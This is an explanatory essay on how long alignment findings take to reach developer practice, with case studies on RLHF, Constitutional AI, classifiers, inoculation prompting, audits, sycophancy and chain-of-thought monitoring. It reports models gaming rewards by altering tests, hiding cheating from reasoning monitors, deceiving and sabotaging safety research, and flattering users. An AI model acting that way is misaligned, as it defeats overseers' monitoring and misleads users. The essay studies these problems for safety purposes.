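# The delay between alignment research results and changes in developer practice, standards and law

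## What happens between a safety finding and a change in practice?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Its results are mostly published as papers and blog posts, which might describe a training method that makes a language model less likely to deceive its users, or a test that detects when a model is cheating on its task. A result protects people only if a company changes how it trains, tests or deploys its systems, either because its staff find the result useful or because a law requires the change.

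Adoption lag is the calendar time from the first report of a safety finding to a stated change in practice. The delay matters because some harms from AI systems have known remedies. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They call the science on child safety and image-based abuse comparatively mature, but think protection is held back by problems with standardisation and adoption, and by how easily people can remove a system's safeguards.

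### From first report to enforcement

The process starts when researchers at a university, company, non-profit or government institute publish a finding. In January 2026, for example, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) reported an experiment on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training text of 6.9-billion-parameter models cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The effect shrank but survived post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model responds. The researchers advised practitioners to consider alignment during pretraining as well as post-training, and released their models, data and tests.

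The next step is replication, in which another group, or a developer interested in the method, checks whether the result holds elsewhere. Two months later, in March 2026, a team at OpenAI published such a check, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* The team made three copies of a model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, after ordinary pretraining. It trained one copy on about 230,000 of the released documents showing AI systems behaving well, trained another on as many showing them behaving badly, and left the third unchanged. All three then went through the same reasoning training in mathematics and code, which imitated the training OpenAI uses for the models it releases.

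On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies ranked as Tice and colleagues would have predicted, though with smaller gaps. The ranking did not hold on tests further from the documents. In most chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored about the same, and in tests where the model acted as an agent, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly. OpenAI called the experiments preliminary. They left out safety training and used one set of documents, which may have been too small. The results therefore don't rule out the idea, but a developer who had adopted the method in January would probably have gained little from it.

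Validation means checking whether a result holds for other models, at larger scale and under a developer's real training procedure. The outcome can move a finding closer to a change in practice or stop it from going further.

Agreement among experts is harder to date, since no body rules on whether an alignment result is true. Researchers write reviews, argue at conferences and occasionally sign a joint document. One such document is the Singapore report, which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes, worked on after a meeting in May 2026. Its main part covers which problems deserve research and does not assess individual findings. A companion part on AI agents sets out ten principles of risk management and draws on what leading developers already do, so in this case practice came before agreement.

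The developer decides whether to adopt a finding. Its researchers and managers weigh the expected benefit against the alignment tax, which is any lost performance or extra development effort or time that comes from making a model aligned. They also consider the risk to the rest of the training procedure. The OpenAI team chose to intervene between pretraining and post-training partly because changes there are easier to make safe than changes to pretraining, "and therefore more likely to be adopted".

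Engineers then have to build the method into production training. They prepare data at full scale, fit the new training stage among the existing ones and test the finished model again, because a later stage can undo the effect of an earlier one. Outsiders sometimes test models at this point too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined three Anthropic models, including a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5, for signs that they would sabotage safety research.

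None of the steps so far requires a public promise. A developer makes one when it publishes a safety framework, a policy that links model capabilities or risks to required safeguards. The company's leadership decides what goes into the framework and can later change it. A technical standard spreads an expectation beyond one company. Committees at a standards body, usually with many members from industry, agree on a specification that laws and contracts can refer to. Legislators can turn the expectation into a legal duty, often leaving an agency to set the details through rulemaking. Regulators and courts enforce the duty, but until they have the staff and powers to check compliance, a company can breach it with little consequence.

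Hardly any finding passes through all of these steps in order. A company that invents a method can take it from experiment to released model without outside replication, expert agreement or publication. A new way of testing or reporting may require no change to training. Legislators can impose a general duty before there is a standard for how to meet it, and a standards committee can draft while developers are still experimenting. But if a finding concerns how to train a model, nobody can skip the engineering step.

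Because the steps overlap, adding up their typical lengths overstates the total time. Health researchers faced the same problem. *How long does biomedical research take?* (Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2015) replaces the single line from laboratory to patient with overlapping tracks for discovery, human trials, reviews, policy and clinical practice. Work on one track often continues after the next has begun, and a treatment that stalls may have to return to an earlier track for more evidence.

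### One finding, several lags

Suppose that researchers publish a training method in January 2030. One developer releases a model trained with it in October 2030, the last of the leading developers follows in January 2033, and a law requires it from January 2036. The adoption lag is nine months if measured to the first release, three years if measured to adoption by all leading developers, and six years if measured to the legal requirement. All three figures are correct, so a writer can choose one that makes the industry look quick or slow. The three-year figure also depends on how "leading developers" is defined, because a new company can join the group and move the date.

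Estimates of delay can be misleading when they omit the start and end points, as an example from medicine shows. Medical researchers often repeat that research takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers that had measured delays in health research and found that few were comparable. Some measured the time from ethical approval to first publication. Others measured the time from publication to a clinical guideline, or from the synthesis of a chemical to its approval by the American drug regulator. Only one study measured the delay up to implementation in practice.

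Three of the sources arrived at the number 17, and they had measured different things:

- Balas and Boren added up the results of separate studies, each covering one stage between original research and use. One of those studies had given a range of 6 to 13 years, and allowing for that range moves the total to anywhere between 17 and 23.
- Grant and colleagues traced papers on the care of newborn babies back through four generations of citations. That took 13 years for artificial surfactant, 21 for intravenous feeding and 17 for the other three advances. Their clock ran from one paper to another, without a patient at either end.
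- Wratschko gave 10 to 17 years from the discovery of a drug to its sale, so here 17 was the upper limit.

Morris and colleagues found the coincidence surprising. One explanation they offer is that citation indexes, other records and people's memories go back only so far, which limits how long a delay researchers can measure.

Delays also vary widely around the average. In one of the studies they reviewed, the median time from a paper's publication to its use in a British guideline was 8 years, and the range was 0 to 49. The average is therefore a poor predictor of how long a single result will take, as heart attack treatment shows. Drugs that dissolve clots became a standard recommendation six years after a review of the evidence supported them, while doctors used lidocaine preventively for 25 years with no evidence that it worked.

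The assumed delay affects the estimated return on research spending. One estimate put the return from British heart research, in better health, at 9% a year, assuming a 17-year delay. The return rose to 13% with a 10-year delay and fell to 6% with a 25-year delay.

The 17-year figure is still widely repeated despite the criticism. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, looked at 135 recent articles citing Balas and Boren and found that 77 of them repeated it. Balas and Boren's analysis in the second half of their paper gave 15.6 years. They took landmark studies in nine clinical areas and found that use of the results grew by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, results would reach 50% of eligible use in 15.6 years, with 6.3 years for the evidence to get into reviews and textbooks and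 9.3 more for doctors to apply it. The 50% threshold is arbitrary, and at the same steady pace use would reach 25% after about 8 years and 80% after 25.

Newer figures look similar and carry the same caveat. *So what?*, an article on implementation science, cites work by Khan and colleagues on five cancer-control practices, which took 13 to 21 years, and 15 on average, to go from publication to implementation. Those delays occurred in ordinary times. For a pandemic, *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* considered how a vaccine might get from research to use in 17 months.

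Hanney and colleagues' proposed remedy is to record dated events and let readers choose the interval. They kept 11 of nearly 200 candidate events, favouring those with an unambiguous date, a clear bearing on the delay and a record that outsiders can generally find. Several of these 11 have a rough equivalent in AI.

| Dated event in medicine | Nearest equivalent for an AI safety finding |
|---|---|
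| Submission of the research proposal | Start of the project, seldom public |
| Main publication of the findings | First paper, preprint or blog post |
| Recognised systematic review | Published replication or joint expert report |
| First use in routine care | First released model trained or tested with the method |
| National policy or guideline | Safety framework, technical standard or law |
| Standard practice | Use by all leading developers |

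The AI column is weakest on the availability of records. Publications and laws are dated, but there is usually no public record of when a company first used a method in production training unless the company discloses it.

### Biases in the AI cases

Findings that nobody adopted have no adoption date, so any average delay leaves them out. Medicine has this problem on a large scale. According to *Barriers and enablers to general practitioner referral of older adults*, a systematic review on hearing care, between 50 and 80% of proposed evidence-based practices never reach the clinic, and the 17-year figure describes only those that do. Similarly, a list of alignment methods now in commercial models can show how long those methods took to be adopted, but not how likely the next finding is to be adopted. Estimating that likelihood would require starting with a list of published findings, following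 each one forward and counting those that were never adopted.

A list of published findings would make the field look more successful than it is if disappointing results came out late. In the medical studies that Morris and colleagues discuss, trials with null or negative results took six to eight years to be published, compared with four to five for positive ones. OpenAI, by contrast, quickly published a mostly negative result on pretraining documents.

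When research happens inside a company, it is harder to decide when the delay begins. OpenAI offered InstructGPT, a model trained with human feedback, in a test version for more than a year before making it the default for its customers, a change that Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) covered on 27 January 2022. The paper describing the method, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), is dated March of that year, so the change in practice came before the paper, though years after the research began.

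This error may be growing, since *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that companies increasingly keep research findings internal. If a finding becomes public only when the product is ready, the company will seem to have adopted it immediately.

Recent findings can also make adoption look faster than it is. If a developer has adopted a January 2026 result by October 2026, the lag is at most nine months. A result that will take three years to be adopted is not yet in the sample. Averages over recent adoptions therefore include only the fast cases, and adoption seems to accelerate even when nothing has changed. Statisticians call this right-censoring, and they usually handle it by keeping the unfinished cases and recording each lag as "at least nine months".

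These biases mostly make adoption look faster or more certain than it is. A long lag can also include useful work. Morris and colleagues point out that some delay is necessary to establish that a treatment is safe and works, and Thomson and colleagues note that the pandemic sped up the use of both new evidence and unproven cures such as ivermectin. The two months that OpenAI's check took were useful in this way. A dated record should separate such work from time when nobody acted on the finding.

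### Serial time and parallel labour

Adding workers shortens some of these steps but not others. Serial time is the time taken by steps that must happen one after another, however large the workforce. Parallel labour is work that people or AI systems can divide up and do at the same time.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *a note about differential technological development*, uses invented numbers to illustrate the difference between research that more people can speed up and research that they can't. Suppose that aligning a highly capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Nine hundred of them can be divided into independent five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other hundred consist of four pieces that each take 25 years regardless of how many people work on them, so the project would still take 25 years if another thousand researchers were hired.

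People disagree about how much real research resembles the four long pieces. A commenter under the post objected that its examples all came from mathematics and theory, and that engineering is far easier to divide up, as rapid technical progress in wartime suggests. The reply was that alignment had not yet become a well-specified engineering problem. Findings ready for adoption are closer to that stage, so the objection applies more strongly to them than to the open theoretical questions the post was about.

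Engineering also has steps that must happen in sequence, however. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More computing power lets a company run more experiments in parallel, but shortening each one takes faster chips or some other technical advance. People and AI agents must also avoid duplicating each other's work and combine what they learn, which limits how many a project can use at once.

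Some steps of adoption can be done in parallel, while others have to be done in sequence. Ten teams can test a finding on ten models in the same week. But engineers cannot examine the finished model until its training ends, and adding people to read the replies does not shorten a three-month public consultation on a draft rule. Some of these limits can be relaxed. Trammell gives the example of a simulator accurate enough to let engineers test many changes to a factory at once, instead of trying them one at a time on the production line.

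## How long have alignment methods taken to reach deployed models?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the longest history of the alignment methods in commercial use. People compare pairs of answers from a model and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

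*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, published in June 2017 by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, introduced the modern version of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their systems played Atari games and controlled simulated robots, one of which learned a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. OpenAI first applied the idea to language models in September 2019. A year later, people preferred its models' summaries of Reddit posts to summaries by human writers. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its customers in January 2022, 55 months after the first paper. It had released a test version earlier, at most 43 months after that paper.

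The measured lag depends a good deal on the starting point. In 2017 nobody sold a general-purpose language model, so there was no product for the method to improve. The lag from the 2019 experiments is 28 months to the change of default and at most 16 months to the test version. These shorter figures better indicate how long a company takes to deploy a method once it works on the kind of system the company sells.

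Leike, who went on to lead alignment research at OpenAI, described the engineering work in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post he wrote after ChatGPT came out. Engineers had to collect prompts and example answers, fine-tune the model on the examples, collect comparisons, train the reward model, run the reinforcement learning and have people evaluate the result. These steps come one after another, and each usually needs debugging and repetition. The pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. By the time of the post, OpenAI could get "a pretty good model" in three months because it could reuse much of the code and data.

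Nine months is about a fifth of the 43, so most of the delay came from the earlier research. The drop from nine months to three is also a drop in the time-to-deployment tax, the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. Leike warned against extrapolating the trend because he expected more capable models to eventually need other techniques, such as AI help in judging answers that people struggle to evaluate. Developers were still building the infrastructure for that. A company that switches to a new technique probably loses some of the time it saved on the old one.

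Other developers copied RLHF fairly quickly once OpenAI had a product. DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022 but never released it. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023, and Meta followed with Llama 2 in July 2023, 18 months after InstructGPT became the default. Some of this knowledge spread as researchers changed employers. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who both co-wrote the 2017 paper, had left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic.

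### Methods developed and used at Anthropic

Most of the short delays on record come from Anthropic. The first is for Constitutional AI, which replaces many of the human judgements in RLHF with a model's judgements. Developers write a list of principles, called the constitution. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles, and is then trained on the rewritten versions. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace human ones in training the reward model.

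Anthropic published its Constitutional AI method in December 2022 and released Claude three months later. In May 2023, it confirmed that Claude used the method and published the principles, some of which came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Based on published statements alone, the lag would therefore be five months, although Claude had been on sale since March. In December 2023, Google's technical report on its first Gemini models described a recipe adapted from Constitutional AI, with variants of Google's content policies as the constitution. The report came 12 months after the first paper and is one of the few cases in which a developer openly credited a rival's safety method.

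Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check what goes into a model and what comes out, and block material such as instructions for making chemical weapons. They do not change the model itself. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples, which a model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. When Anthropic published the method at the end of January 2025, it reported that the filters cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%.

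Anthropic deployed the filters with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, just under four months later. It spent part of that time testing them. In February it invited the public to attack a demonstration version with eight levels of forbidden questions, and four of the 339 participants got through all eight. Skipping this validation would have shortened the delay but would not have been an improvement.

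Developers can add a filter of this kind without retraining the main model, which probably shortened the delay before deployment. The method's spread is hard to follow because other developers run filters of their own design, and an outsider usually can't tell whether those filters draw on Anthropic's paper.

Inoculation prompting reached deployed models even faster. It addresses reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, for example by altering the tests that check its code. If training rewards the cheating, the model may learn that it is the sort of system that cheats, and act accordingly in unrelated situations. To prevent this, developers add an instruction during training that permits or requests the bad behaviour. The model then learns to cheat when told to, and is less likely to cheat once developers remove the instruction.

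Two research teams, one of which included Anthropic staff, published papers on inoculation prompting in early October 2025. On 21 November, Anthropic reported experiments in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable largely prevented the deception and sabotage. Anthropic said it had started using the technique to train Claude, which puts the lag at under two months. It did not say when it started, so it may have been using the technique before the October papers appeared.

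The order of events was certainly reversed for automated behavioural audits. In these audits, one model, the auditor, plays a user and invents the surroundings, such as a company's email system, while trying to draw the model under test into misbehaviour. A third model, the judge, reads and scores the transcripts. Anthropic's pilot risk report (2025) includes the instructions for the auditor and the judge, along with the short scenario descriptions that start each conversation.

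Anthropic released a public version of the tool, called Petri, in October 2025, with 111 such scenarios and results for 14 models from several developers. It had already used earlier versions for the system cards of Claude 4 in May, about five months before the public release, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's tests and known risks.) AISI also used a pre-release copy of Petri to build some of its tests of Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic continued the audits in 2026 on models including Opus 4.6.

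Developers can adopt tests more easily than training methods, because they can run an audit on a finished model, and a poor audit does not make the model worse. But they may publish a bad result and still release the model on schedule.

### Sycophancy, and a test that came late

RLHF contributed to sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, and developers were slow to test for it. Booth recalls in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that people hailed RLHF as a safety breakthrough in 2022 because it curbed racist and misogynistic replies. But the method rewards answers that human graders like, and people tend to like hearing that they are right.

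Researchers had measured sycophancy by December 2022, when Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Discovering language model behaviors with model-written evaluations*. They gave models a short description of a user followed by a question on which opinions differ. On questions about philosophy and language research, the largest models sided with the user's likely view more than 90% of the time, and RLHF did not remove this tendency. In October 2023 Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five leading assistants they tested, including GPT-4. They also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, which suggested that the training data was a cause.

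Eighteen months after that second paper, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had concluded by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as they wanted. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

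According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but managers went ahead because the update did well on the standard tests and the small group of users who tried it liked it.

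OpenAI admitted that it had no "specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy", although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress rather than to block a launch. So its researchers knew of the finding and its written principles reflected it, but the company had not turned it into a release criterion, a test result that a developer requires before it releases a model.

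OpenAI made the admission in the second and longer of its two accounts, published on 2 May. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to revise training, let more users test models before release and expand its evaluations. In the second, it also promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to hold back a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasted the missing test with OpenAI's earlier public promises of "rigorous measurement" and concluded that the company had released the update prematurely.

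The system card for GPT-5, published on 7 August 2025, included a sycophancy test on which GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower is better). It came three months after the promise and 32 months after the first measurements. If OpenAI could prepare and publish a test in three months, technical difficulty cannot explain much of the 28-month delay before the withdrawal. A bad public experience seems to have prompted OpenAI to act after two papers had not. However, outsiders can't tell from a published score whether a worse one would have stopped the launch.

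Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 also covered sycophancy, and Google included it in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. The comparisons remain hard to use because each developer can still choose the measure and the baseline. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's report, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Google compared the new model with one predecessor on some measures and a different one on others, so that the new model always won, with sycophancy as the clearest example.

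### The advice to leave written reasoning alone

Adoption has no single date when a finding is a reason for developers to avoid something. One example comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, so overseers have a chance to read what a model is planning. In experiments early in 2025, a weaker model caught a stronger one cheating on coding tasks far more often when it could read the stronger model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and final output. When the researchers used the weaker model's verdicts as part of the reward, behaviour improved at first. With more training, the stronger model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

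The lesson for developers is to keep the chain of thought away from the graders, the programs or models that set the reward in training. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni, Mikulik and colleagues more broadly asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect the chance to monitor reasoning, which they called fragile. A company could do so without changing anything an outsider could see, so it is difficult to tell which companies adopted the advice and when.

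OpenAI had announced the narrower practice before either publication, six months ahead of the experiments. When it introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it explained that it could not train rules or user preferences into the chain of thought if it wanted to read the model's unaltered thinking.

Keeping to the practice proved harder. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use untrustworthy AI systems safely, listed Anthropic's lapses in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Graders saw Claude Opus 4's reasoning because Anthropic had apparently not decided whether to prevent this. A technical error later exposed the reasoning in a very small number of Opus 4.6's episodes, near the end of its training. A separate error affected Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview, exposing the reasoning in about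 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, seven months after the July advice.

Redwood Research guessed that several groups had been building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It thought that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error, and the arithmetic supports this. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 independent samples include no faulty episodes is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, so the same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it. Redwood estimated that a fairly reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks. This is an outsider's estimate, but even if the true figure is several times higher, the work required would not explain the delay.

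Priorities might explain why Anthropic and OpenAI differ. Redwood noted that Anthropic's risk report did not rely heavily on the readability of its models' reasoning, and thought that the company took more care over the parts of its safety plan that mattered more to it. OpenAI relies on readability much more. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

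OpenAI made this mistake too, although Redwood had praised it for apparently keeping its chains of thought free of such pressure. OpenAI then built an automatic detector, ran it on past training and found that graders had seen the reasoning in some of it, including 1.5% of the trajectories (recorded attempts at a task) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

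OpenAI argued that the lapse had done little harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability score stayed about the same through the affected stages. The company also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got a similar score, but it did not repeat this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the news would otherwise have caused.

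The remaining worry concerns rare events. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every thousand affected trajectories, and the grader penalized it only then, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its average monitorability score barely changed. The reviewer put the chance of this sort of outcome at perhaps 3%, but OpenAI's published evidence could not rule it out. This was partly because OpenAI treats the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive, so outsiders could not work out how much pressure the faulty grading had applied.

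Google's position is less clear, but its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes measurements that its rivals could use, from a run in which training acted on the reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate.

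That is direct evidence for the advice, from a developer with no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Google described the affected run as small and said that it was not part of any production model. It is unclear from the quoted passage whether graders ever saw the reasoning of Gemini models that Google released, and only the company can settle that. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), Google DeepMind's alignment team reported a significant investment in monitoring and said that it was preparing for when reasoning is no longer readable. The team expects to rely next on AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model is trying to get round them, and has built monitors into agents that Google uses internally.

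Even full compliance with the advice might not keep reasoning readable. Redwood Research pointed out that developers train new models partly on the output of older ones, which can pass on unwanted behavior, and that rewarding only the final answer can still change the reasoning before it. Wang and colleagues studied two warning signs: how much a model can work out without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes. Better pretraining and some changes of architecture increased the first, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase the second. The team calls both signs imperfect, but expects from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. The advice therefore loses value with time, and a developer that takes three years to follow it may have little readable reasoning left to preserve.

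Measurement can also lag behind release. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its written reasoning than any model current in October 2026, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that revealed it did not yet exist.

### The intervals side by side

The table counts whole calendar months from the first public report. A negative number means that use, or a stated policy, came first.

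| Method or advice | First public report | Use with a released model | Months | Use by another organisation | Months from first report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017 | OpenAI, InstructGPT as default, January 2022 | 55 (at most 43 to the test version) | Anthropic, Claude, March 2023 | 69 |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | Anthropic, Claude, March 2023 | 3 | Google, Gemini, December 2023 | 12 |
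| Tests for sycophancy | December 2022 | OpenAI, GPT-5, August 2025 | 32 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 29 |
| Constitutional Classifiers | January 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 4 | Unclear | – |
| Keeping graders away from reasoning | March 2025 | OpenAI, stated policy for o1, September 2024 | −6, with later lapses | Lapses at Anthropic; unclear at Google | – |
| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | Anthropic, Claude training, by November 2025 | 1 or less | Unclear | – |
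| Automated audits (Petri) | October 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 4, May 2025 | −5 | AISI, tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | −1 |

The seven main intervals have an average of 12 months and a median of three months, but neither figure is much use as a forecast. None of the intervals is within seven months of the average, and the median mostly reflects how many of the seven come from Anthropic.

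Who did the research seems to explain some of the spread. Anthropic took four months or less to use Constitutional AI, Constitutional Classifiers and inoculation prompting, and its own staff had worked on all three. In the two cases where a company adopted a rival's published work, Google took 12 months to use Constitutional AI and OpenAI took 32 months to use sycophancy tests. Two cases are too few to establish a typical delay between companies, and the RLHF row is hard to classify because people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. In-house research has sometimes been slow to reach products too. OpenAI staff helped to write the 2017 paper on RLHF, 55 months before InstructGPT became the default, and Anthropic's entry for sycophancy tests comes 29 months after a paper written mostly by its own staff. Even so, Anthropic's shortest intervals are a poor guide to how soon a developer will adopt work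 from a university or a rival.

The rows also seem to show adoption speeding up, from 55 months for a 2017 method to a month or less for a 2025 one. Some of this speedup is probably real, because by 2025 developers had products, training pipelines and safety staff that hardly existed in 2017. Leike's drop from nine months to three is a direct measurement of one such gain. The rest may come from right-censoring, which leaves out recent methods that nobody has adopted yet.

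On 5 November 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, reported that one such method had reduced cheating by using signals from inside a model as part of the reward. Booth writes that Goodfire has tried this only on models about 1/300 the size of the leading ones. Developers also have a reason to hesitate, because Redwood Research warns that training against a model's internal signals, like training against its written reasoning, can make those signals less reliable for monitoring. The method might enter production within months or never, and the numbers in the table are consistent with either outcome.

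## What makes a developer adopt a result quickly or slowly?

Whether a company adopts an alignment method depends partly on the burdens that come with it. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike sorted these burdens, or taxes, into three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the same model. A development tax is the money, computing power and staff time that go into alignment. A time-to-deployment tax is the wait before an aligned model is ready. At OpenAI, this wait fell from nine months to three.

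Researchers have mostly measured the performance tax as a drop in test scores. Leike preferred to measure the extra computing power the aligned model needs, while answering, to do as well as the unaligned one. A model can use extra computing power by writing several answers and keeping the best. If it has to write two answers to every question instead of one, it uses twice the computing power, a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers on 10% of tasks and one on the rest, it uses on average 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times the original computing power, a tax of 30%. Leike's post gives 40%, but a reader pointed out that this mistakenly counts all four answers as extra, when the model would have written one of them anyway.

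Leike thought even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive, because business customers can easily switch to a rival's model. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The safeguards blocked some legitimate uses, and the two rivals became more popular. He added that the products differed in other ways, so the safeguards may not explain the difference in popularity.

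A performance tax can also be negative, as it was for InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI's customers therefore had a reason unrelated to safety to want the aligned model. The comparison left out content restrictions, which may have their own performance tax.

Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT's development tax, the added cost of aligning the model, was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. Most of this added cost would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller, so it is a smaller share of the development cost of a bigger model. Delaying a release is expensive even for a company without competitors, because it loses a day's sales for each day it holds back a model customers would pay for.

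The balance changes when the aligned model is an automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that proposes, runs and evaluates alignment experiments with little human direction, because such an agent does not have to win customers. Suppose its work on a new model used computing power worth 1% of the model's development cost. A performance tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%, which a developer could probably afford. Leike thought delay would still matter, because developers would have to slow down or pause if alignment could not keep up with their models' abilities.

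### Pressure and inconvenience

Buck Shlegeris, then chief technology officer of Redwood Research, proposed a simple model in which developers use a reliable alignment method if the pressure on them to use it exceeds the inconvenience of using it. He was answering a forum user in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA* (2021), who had asked him to imagine a future in which the richest developers ignored cheap and effective alignment tools.

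Pressure to adopt a result can come from a company's leaders, employees, investors and customers, or from regulators. Shlegeris pointed out that the same groups already get companies to spend money on animal welfare and the environment.

A method can be inconvenient even when it has no performance tax. It might require a programming language that lacks the usual machine-learning tools, a training process with more parts that can go wrong, or skills the company doesn't have. It might also need independent testers whose warnings managers take seriously. Shlegeris had the impression that machine-learning researchers dislike dealing with the people who label data, and so make too little use of methods that depend on them.

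He would have been fairly surprised if developers ignored an easy method out of indifference. He thought it more plausible that they would care somewhat but still find the method too much trouble. Redwood hoped to prevent this by trying methods out on a small scale, solving the practical problems and training people who could later help developers. If a method made a company's models uncompetitive, even strong pressure might not be enough to get it adopted.

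The model is useful as a checklist, but it predicts little, because nobody can measure pressure and inconvenience on the same scale. If a company ignores a method, one can always say afterwards that the inconvenience must have outweighed the pressure. The model also treats adoption as a single decision, but a company can decide to follow advice and then fail to carry it out, as OpenAI did when its graders saw some of its AI models' written reasoning.

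Shlegeris also guessed that perhaps 30% of the risk of an accidental AI catastrophe comes from cases in which researchers more or less solve the alignment problem in time but developers don't use the solution. He gave no calculation, and he wrote this in 2021, before any company sold a chatbot trained with human feedback. If the figure is even roughly right, though, research on alignment methods alone leaves a large part of the risk in place.

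### Fitting a change into a finished product

Rohin Shah leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In an interview recorded in December 2025 for Rob Wiblin's podcast, 80,000 Hours, he described the inconvenience from inside a company and said the opinions were his alone.

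Google has to produce one set of weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, for each version of Gemini. With those weights, the model must follow instructions, speak many languages, run fast and behave safely. Shah guessed that there are about 100 such requirements. A change meant to improve one can unexpectedly damage others, so engineers have to check each change against the other requirements. Shah's team knows of many ways to improve safety but can introduce only a few at a time.

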